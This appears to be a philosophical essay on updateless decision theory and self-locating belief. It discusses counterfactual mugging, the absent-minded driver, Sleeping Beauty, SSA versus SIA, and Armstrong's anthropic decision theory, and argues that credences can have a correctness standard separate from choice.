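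People's intuitions about whether to pay depend on how the story is told. LessWrong's reference page *Counterfactual Mugging* reports a suggestion by the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that most people would agree to pay if Omega were a regular part of their world and often made such offers. Another commenter under Nesov's post replaces Omega with a neighbour called Bob. While you are out, Bob spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize, and it loses. Most of those who replied thought you should pay him back. But others noted that you will go on living next to Bob, and that he might have given you the prize even if you weren't the sort of person who would repay him.

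Choosing the prior is a further difficulty. One commenter invents No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − q) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000q, so paying is the better policy only if q is below about 0.33. When Omega appears, you know you are not meeting No-mega, but an updateless agent still uses the q from its prior. Defenders of paying reply that there is no reason to expect a No-mega, so q is tiny. This is sensible, but the recommendation then depends on how likely the agent once thought each encounter was, and later evidence about which one it is having can't correct a bad estimate.

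An agent could limit the problem by choosing a later starting point. Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, considers an agent that keeps the commitments it would have made around the time it came into existence, once it knew the basic facts about the universe. It doesn't make them all then because it can't think through every possible commitment at once. *Embedded Agency* raises a related limit: UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise. The driver's earlier self could easily do so, since there are only two intersections. Someone who first hears of Omega when it asks for money never foresaw the request, so they have to decide what their earlier self would have thought of it.

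### Learning how to count

In the 2018 post *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities*, cousin_it argues that a UDT agent can, in one sense, learn whether per-visit or per-trip counting is right, even if it never revises its prior.

The argument uses a game without memory loss. In each round, an event with odds of 1 to 10 may occur. If it does, the player becomes 100 identical copies. Otherwise nothing happens. The player can choose to have each copy receive a dollar if the copying happens, or to receive a dollar if it doesn't. Everyone then remembers the result and plays the next round.

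Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the probability that a player will find he has been copied is 1/11, the ordinary probability of the event. This resembles per-trip credence. The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each outcome by the number of people in it, as per-visit credence does. This gives odds of 1 × 100 to 10 × 1 in favor of his having been copied, or a probability of 10/11. A player who was sure of SSA but found himself copied round after round would feel like someone who is sure that a coin is fair and sees it land heads every time.

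To show that UDT can respond to this feeling, cousin_it compares the game with an ordinary one. In the ordinary game, a single hidden coin toss sets the chance of being copied to either 1/11 or 10/11 for every round. A player should update on each result, which changes the odds between the two hypotheses by a factor of 10. After being copied five times and not copied three times, the player should favour 10/11 by 100 to 1 and bet on being copied again.

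In the real game, which has no hidden coin, the UDT agent gives each person who may exist at the end a fixed weight halfway between that person's SSA and SIA probabilities. It then chooses the policy with the highest weighted payoff. A policy can specify a different bet for each set of memories. A player who remembers being copied many times has descendants with a high SIA probability and a low SSA probability, and his bets affect only them.

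| What the player remembers | SIA weight to SSA weight | Share of his descendants' weight that goes to being copied next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Copied once | 10 to 1 | 0.83 |
| Not copied once | 1 to 10 | 0.17 |
| Copied five times, not copied three times | 100 to 1 | 0.90 |

So the player bets on being copied if he has been copied in more than half the rounds so far, and against it if he has been copied in fewer. He bets exactly as if he had started with equal credence in the two ways of counting and updated on his experience, but the weights never changed. As with the lit sign, the policy contains different instructions for different observations.

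But the players don't all learn the same thing. Suppose eleven people play one round and exactly one of them is copied. Of the 110 players who now exist, 100 bet in line with SIA and 10 in line with SSA. Most current players therefore favour SIA, but the successors of ten of the original eleven favour SSA. Which result is typical depends on whether we count people now or people at the start, which was the original dispute. cousin_it accepts that someone who favours neither view can't tell what the agent is learning, but still hopes that evidence might settle the question.

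A commenter under the post objects more generally that, with other weights, the agent would appear to follow almost any rule for updating, including irrational ones. In the commenter's example, a series of ten coin tosses creates copies on tails, and every copy soon learns the results. Suppose the agent cares a lot about money its copies receive just after heads, tails, heads, but very little about money they receive after the next toss, however it lands. It will then bet as if it were very confident in that sequence and certain to lose that confidence one toss later. Ordinary updating rules this out because today's credence must equal one's expected credence tomorrow.

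The objection seems right. In the ordinary game, the player can be right or wrong about the hidden coin. In the copying game, the agent's bets follow from its starting weights, which cousin_it set at half SSA and half SIA. Replying to another commenter, cousin_it counts it as an advantage that one could also give a third of the weight to whichever person is physically continuous with the original player, so that the agent would seem to learn about that view too. But if the same construction can make an agent appear to learn any view built into its weights, the construction's success with SSA and SIA is no evidence that either is true.

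## Competing answers to what credences are for

Wei Dai complained in 2009 that UDT works but makes no use of the probability of being at X. Some have replied that this probability has a different use, which is to predict what the driver will see. Others think he can do without it, or that probabilities in general measure what an agent cares about. Such a probability might also help an agent who has to choose before he can work out a whole policy. These answers are easier to compare once we separate three things that people call "probability".

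### Chances, priors and self-locating credences

The driver's problem can involve three kinds of probability:

- The *chance* of the randomising device. A fair die has a 1/3 chance of landing on 1 or 2.
- The *prior* over possible worlds, which measures how likely the agent thought each way the world might be before making any observations.
- The *self-locating credence*, such as the driver's 3/5 that he is at X.

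The prior has had little to do so far because the driver is certain about the road. Suppose instead that he is only 75% sure that the second exit leads home and the first to the disastrous area, and thinks it 25% likely that they are the other way round. The ex ante value of continuing with probability p is then

¾(4p − 3p²) + ¼(4 − 4p + p²) = 1 + 2p − 2p²,

which is highest at p = 1/2. He should now toss a coin at each intersection instead of exiting on two faces of a die.

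A change in the prior can change the best policy. The chances matter too, since a driver with a loaded die would have to choose different faces to exit on. UDT needs both the prior and the chances to calculate the best policy, so only the self-locating credence is in dispute.

### Credences as predictions

In October 2014, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, published *"Solving" selfishness for UDT* on LessWrong. A reader called lackofcheese argued in replies, collected in *All of lackofcheese's Comments + Replies*, that the strongest argument against using self-locating probabilities in decisions comes from problems like the driver's, where the probabilities depend on what the agent decides. lackofcheese asked "what use are the probabilities?" if an agent can find the right answer by comparing strategies, as UDT does.

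Another commenter answered that probabilities have a foundation independent of decision theory because they encode beliefs about events, such as what you expect to see when you look outside. In the driver's problem, they remain accurate and still match how often he sees things, but they no longer bear on his decisions in quite the same way. The commenter accepted that it makes little sense for the driver to have a single unqualified belief before he decides.

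This answer gives the driver's credence a clear use and favours counting per visit. Suppose each intersection has a sign with its letter on it, which the driver reads only after he has rolled his die, so it can't affect his choice. In 900 trips he reads 1,500 signs, and 900 of them say X. With the per-visit credence of 3/5 he would expect this number, while with a credence of 2/3 he would expect 1,000.

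Now suppose he reads only one sign on each trip, chosen at random if he passes two. He reads 900 signs, of which 600 say X. A driver with per-visit credences can predict this as well. When he finds that he is about to read a sign, he raises his credence in X from 3/5 to 2/3, since a visit on a trip that ends at X is twice as likely as any other to include a reading. If a driver with per-trip credences updates in the same way, he goes from 2/3 to 3/4, which is too high. (A double halfer can recalculate from the new set-up and get 2/3, but he would still be wrong about the 1,500 signs.)

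A defender of per-trip credence can reply that 2/3 is the correct prediction for a different quantity, the average across trips of the share of each trip's signs that say X. That is true, but it isn't what the driver wants to know when he is about to look at a sign.

Armstrong objected that "what I expect to see" is unclear once an agent can be copied. Suppose someone makes ten identical copies of you, then shows nine of them one thing and the tenth another. The obvious probability of seeing what the tenth sees is 10%, but it might be 50% on a view of personal identity that doesn't distinguish between identical copies. Armstrong also wondered whether the answer changes if someone later merges the copies. When lackofcheese suggested that the correct theory of identity might settle such questions, Armstrong replied that the theory's only role seemed to be supplying probabilities that don't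 influence actions.

The objection is weaker when applied to the driver than to the copies. The driver is one man who sees one sign at a time. He forgets what he saw, but we can still count his visits to the intersections, and we don't have to decide which of several people he will turn out to be.

lackofcheese had two other objections. Self-locating probabilities lead to apparent absurdities that ordinary ones avoid, and they don't apply as widely as UDT. The other commenter admitted to having no general solution but said that confusion has usually been a sign that we don't understand something, and not that there is nothing to understand. lackofcheese's second objection is good if the question is how to choose, since a more general method that is just as simple is better. But it doesn't make the forecast about the signs any less accurate, and lackofcheese did not go on to reject self-locating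 probability altogether.

### Choosing from preferences alone

Armstrong (2017) develops the opposing view in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, a theory for problems about copies and memory loss. ("Anthropic" reasoning takes account of the fact that one exists, or is in a particular place, to make the observation.) He argues that probability is the wrong tool for these problems because the usual ways of giving it meaning fail. Long-run frequencies give two answers in Sleeping Beauty. Calibration has the same problem, because someone who gives probability 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time, and that could mean in half of her estimates or in half of the experiments. He also thinks we shouldn't expect to have good intuitions about duplication and amnesia drugs, because our ancestors never had to deal with them.

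Armstrong also points out that people with different credences can make all the same choices, as evidential halfers and causal thirders generally do. Arguments from betting are among the strongest reasons for having subjective probabilities, but here they don't settle which ones to have.

So he works out Beauty's choices from things that both sides accept: the chance of the coin, the fact that her wakings will lead to the same decision, and what she values. His main principle is that an agent can commit herself to a later decision, unless she will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences by then. Suppose that every time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Her highest price depends on her values:

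| What Beauty wants to maximise | Value of buying at price x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Money for a cause, or the total wellbeing of her wakings | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x | £2/3 |
| The average wellbeing of her wakings | ½(1 − x) − ½x | £1/2 |

One would expect the first price from a thirder and the second from a halfer. Neither calculation uses her credence, on waking, that the coin landed tails.

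Selfishness is harder to define. Armstrong imagines that heads creates either Sleeping Beauty or an otherwise identical woman called Snow White, with equal probability, and tails creates both. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she is indifferent to the world that contains Snow White alone, so buying at price x is worth ½(1 − x) − ¼x to her and she will pay up to £2/3. If she identifies with whoever has her psychology, she cares about the woman in the heads world whichever one it is, and will pay up to £1/2. Both versions also need the principle that agents should choose alike in two problems if their possible joint decisions, and what each is worth to them, are the same.

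For agents who are not exact copies, Armstrong introduces the *linking*, a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For two copies of Beauty, "We will choose the same" is self-confirming, but "We will choose differently" is not, because copies who believed it would still reason alike and make the same choice. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory (ADT) accepts self-confirming linkings with any agent who would do likewise, then maximises expected payoff using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. For example, suppose each copy has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour and valuing it at an extra 5 pence. The copies can still rely on making the same choice if the price is below £2/3 or more than 5 pence above it.

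Armstrong describes ADT as the anthropic version of UDT. For the driver, it gives p = 2/3, since he gets one payoff per trip. Under ADT, he should pay up to 3/5 for a ticket on X, offered at every visit, if he cares about his total winnings, but up to 2/3 if he cares about his average winnings per visit on each trip.

Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* records a change of mind. Its author had defended a physics-based theory of anthropic probability, but in 2015 added an ending that calls most of the earlier reasoning partly confused. On the new view, you should think of yourself as all your copies at once and rely on non-anthropic priors. A driver who thought this way would say that he is at X and, on most trips, also at Y. That description is useful for planning, but it doesn't help a passenger who wants to know which sign she is about to see.

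According to Armstrong, which frequency is right depends on what the agent values. Suppose Beauty wants to maximise the average wellbeing of everyone she cares about, who may include people outside the experiment. The most she will pay is £1/2 if there are no such people, about 57 pence if there is one, and about 65 pence if there are ten. This price approaches £2/3 as the number grows. Armstrong compares this to a known difficulty with per-trip methods, whose results can change with the class of observers one includes.

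Beauty's price clearly isn't her credence, since it would be absurd for her to grow more confident of tails because she cares about more bystanders. Armstrong therefore has a strong case that her purchases don't reveal her credence, but this doesn't show that she has none. A man who doesn't care what happens to his family after his death may refuse to pay anything for life insurance, and nobody would infer that he has no opinion about whether he will die. The ambiguity about frequencies doesn't show that Beauty lacks a credence either. "What share of her wakings follow tails?" and "In what share of experiments does the coin land tails?" are both clear questions, and she can answer both accurately.

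Moving the problem from beliefs to preferences doesn't always remove it. In the 2014 discussion, lackofcheese considers a machine that creates either Jack or Roger after heads and both of them after tails. Each man cares only about himself, but until he learns his name, he averages over the people he might be. A ticket that pays £1 on tails is worth 50 pence to him. If he learns that he is Jack, he can rule out the world that contains only Roger, and the ticket's value rises to 67 pence. The same happens if he learns that he is Roger. So before he learns his name, he refuses to pay 55 pence for the ticket, although he knows he would gladly pay that much after learning either name.

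Armstrong replied that this averaging rule isn't a proper preference over states of the world, because it mixes preference with probability. That seems right, but if some preferences are incoherent in this way, someone has to explain which ones an agent may have when he doesn't know who or where he is. *Where do selfish values come from?* considers whether selfish agents should freeze their values, rewind them, or keep an "irrational" decision theory, and reaches no conclusion. Its author suspects that selfishness raises as many hard philosophical problems as altruism.

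### Probabilities as weights of concern

Armstrong keeps the prior over possible worlds, but some people want to reinterpret that too. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai lists several views of what a probability is, with difficulties for each. On one view, some possible worlds are more real than others, and probabilities measure how real they are. But which worlds are more real seems arbitrary, and an agent who hasn't observed anything has no information about the process that determines which ones are. On another view, all possible worlds are real, and the probability of a world is how much an agent cares about it.

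This sounds odd at first, but Wei Dai points out that standard decision theories end up multiplying probabilities by utilities, or payoffs. Only the products affect what an agent does. Consider again the driver who is 75% sure that home is at the second exit. A second driver thinks the two layouts equally likely, but cares three times as much about how his trip goes if home is at the second exit. The value of continuing with probability p is, for him,

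½ × 3(4p − 3p²) + ½(4 − 4p + p²) = 2 + 4p − 4p².

This is twice what it is for the first driver, so both should toss a coin. We couldn't tell from any policy they chose which driver had the stronger belief and which had the stronger concern.

One LessWrong commenter uses a version of UDT that has no probabilities, only a utility function over combined outcomes, each of which specifies what happens in every possible world. In counterfactual mugging, "lose $100 after tails and gain $10,000 after heads" is one combined outcome and "nothing happens after either" is another. An agent who prefers the first will pay Omega, and we can predict this without assigning a probability to heads. The commenter notes that if we do assign probabilities to such an agent in Sleeping Beauty, the coin's probabilities can vary with how the agent's utility function combines the outcomes.

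This view makes sense of a strange feature of UDT, which is that the agent still gives the heads world as much weight as before after the coin has landed tails. If the weight measures concern, the agent can know that it is in the tails world and still care about what happens in the heads world. Keeping the same weight would look like ignoring evidence if the weight were a belief. *what does probability really mean*, a later post prompted by Wei Dai's, reports that many people seem to prefer this view, although the post's author has reservations. Some philosophers of quantum mechanics have proposed something similar for the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality.

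The main difficulty with treating credences as degrees of concern is that evidence can count against a belief but not against a concern. Suppose a driver gives nearly all his weight to worlds in which his fair die always lands on 6. His record of past rolls counts heavily against this weighting if it is a belief. If it is a concern, he has made no mistake and just doesn't care much about the worlds in which the die behaves normally. A defender can reply that agents may care about whatever they like. But it is hard to see how what a driver cares about could explain why he should expect about 300 disasters in 900 trips when he follows the best policy.

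The view also leaves the self-locating question open, because the weights apply to whole worlds. The driver could extend them to visits by counting per visit or per trip, but these would be two ways of caring, so neither could be more accurate than the other.

*Probabilities are not the right concept* raises a related doubt about ordinary forecasts. If someone gives a 10% probability to rain in her town tomorrow, the author argues, the number doesn't refer to any tangible fact about the world. The weather may involve some real randomness, but she doesn't mean that by 10%. The driver's 3/5 is the kind of probability that people find most suspicious, yet it matches a definite quantity, the share of his visits that are to X. The rain forecast is about a single day, so it has no comparable frequency until we group it with other forecasts.

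### Credences for choosing on the spot

The commenter who defended prediction in 2014 also thought credences had a modest practical use. Causal decision theory gives the right price for a 50% chance of winning $1, even if it isn't the correct theory in general. Similarly, an agent can use self-locating credences in problems simple enough for them to work, and the commenter thought Sleeping Beauty was one of these.

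To see how this could help the driver, suppose he finds a telephone at the intersection, which he hadn't planned for. He can ring home to say that he has passed the first exit. The call is worth $5 to him if it is true and costs him $3 if it is false, and there is a telephone at both intersections. With a credence of 3/5 in being at X, he calculates

2/5 × $5 − 3/5 × $3 = $0.20,

so he should call. A full comparison of policies agrees: he reaches Y on two thirds of his trips, so always calling brings him 2/3 × $5 − $3, or about $0.33 per trip.

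The driver could have made the full comparison, since it is short. But tomorrow he may find a different opportunity, and he can use his credence of 3/5 again without reviewing all the possible trips. He doesn't need to know how the road is laid out if he has a reliable record of how often he has been at each intersection. An agent with thousands of possible histories would save much more work.

On this account, a causal driver needs the per-visit credence. With a credence of 2/3 in being at X, he would expect to lose $0.33 by calling, so he would pass up a profitable policy. An evidential driver can use the per-trip credence instead, but he has to add up the results of whole trips, which removes most of the saving.

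The shortcut is less reliable when a choice affects where the driver goes, as it did for the driver who stayed at the inn every night. For this reason, lackofcheese was willing to call using credences "a correct way" to solve Sleeping Beauty, but not the right way if a method at least as simple works more widely.

The view that credences are *for* this has a more basic problem. A driver who could compare all policies instantly would not need the shortcut, yet 60% of his visits would still be to X. Usefulness also can't be what makes a credence correct, because the reversed credences that earned Beauty more money in Conitzer's game are incorrect. We can only judge them incorrect by some other standard.

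### Whether a belief needs a practical use

In the comments on *probabilities are not the right concept*, a reader asks what probabilities are supposed to fail at. They might fail at describing how people think, at epistemic rationality (having the right beliefs), or at instrumental rationality (achieving one's goals). Someone who thinks the driver's 3/5 is a good belief can agree that he doesn't need it to achieve his goals.

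But some philosophers doubt that we can cleanly separate credence from choice. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz finds it more promising to define strength of belief partly through choice than to treat it as the intensity of a certain feeling. If it were such a feeling, it would be hard to see why rational people should act in line with it, or why it should respond to evidence. On the choice-based definition, to say that someone has a credence of 3/5 is partly to say that she is disposed, or ought to be disposed, to make certain choices.

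This is a serious worry for anyone who wants the UDT driver to have a self-locating credence. He will roll his die the same way whether his credence in X is 3/5 or 2/3, or he has no credence in X at all. He may buy tickets on X, but he sets the price by comparing policies, and the price changes with the terms of sale. Even his answer to the passenger is an action, so he can choose that by policy too. We can predict everything he will do from his prior and his preferences, without mentioning a self-locating credence, so it is fair to ask what we add by saying that he has one.

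Suppose, though, that the passenger offers him $100 to say that this is certainly X. The best policy is to say it. We would understand that he didn't believe what he said, and we could explain why it was wrong to claim certainty, since the sign would read Y on 40% of his visits. So we have a notion of what he should believe that is separate from what he would gain by saying or doing something. Someone who ties belief to choice may answer that we are still thinking of choices he would make in other circumstances, such as how he would bet if he cared only about the next few moments. That may be true, but it is a much weaker requirement, because it allows him to have a credence that makes no difference to any choice he actually faces.

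Ordinary beliefs often make no difference to what we do. You may believe that the last person to leave the train before you boarded was wearing a hat. You will never have a reason to act on this belief, but it is still true or false, and a photograph could show which. The driver's belief about where he is can be right or wrong in the same way, and his credences can be well or badly calibrated over many visits even if his passengers never ask about them.

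If belief has its own standard of correctness, we can argue about the driver's credence without first asking how well he would do by acting on it. Schwarz argued in 2008 that the driver's paradox rests on the thirder's way of counting and disappears for halfers. That is a reason to count per trip if credences exist to guide choices, but a weak one if they are meant to reflect evidence. By contrast, Ackermans's *Sleeping Beauty* (2024), an earlier version of the argument from Beauty's dreams, uses only rules about belief, without bets or payoffs, to conclude that everyone should be a thirder. The rules are ordinary updating, equal credence in possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish, and the principle that one's credence in an event should match its known chance.

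Accuracy alone doesn't determine which credence the driver should have, because adding his errors favours a different credence from averaging them within each trip. One reason to add them is that each of his beliefs is about the intersection he is at, and a mistake about where he is doesn't become half as large just because he will pass another intersection later.
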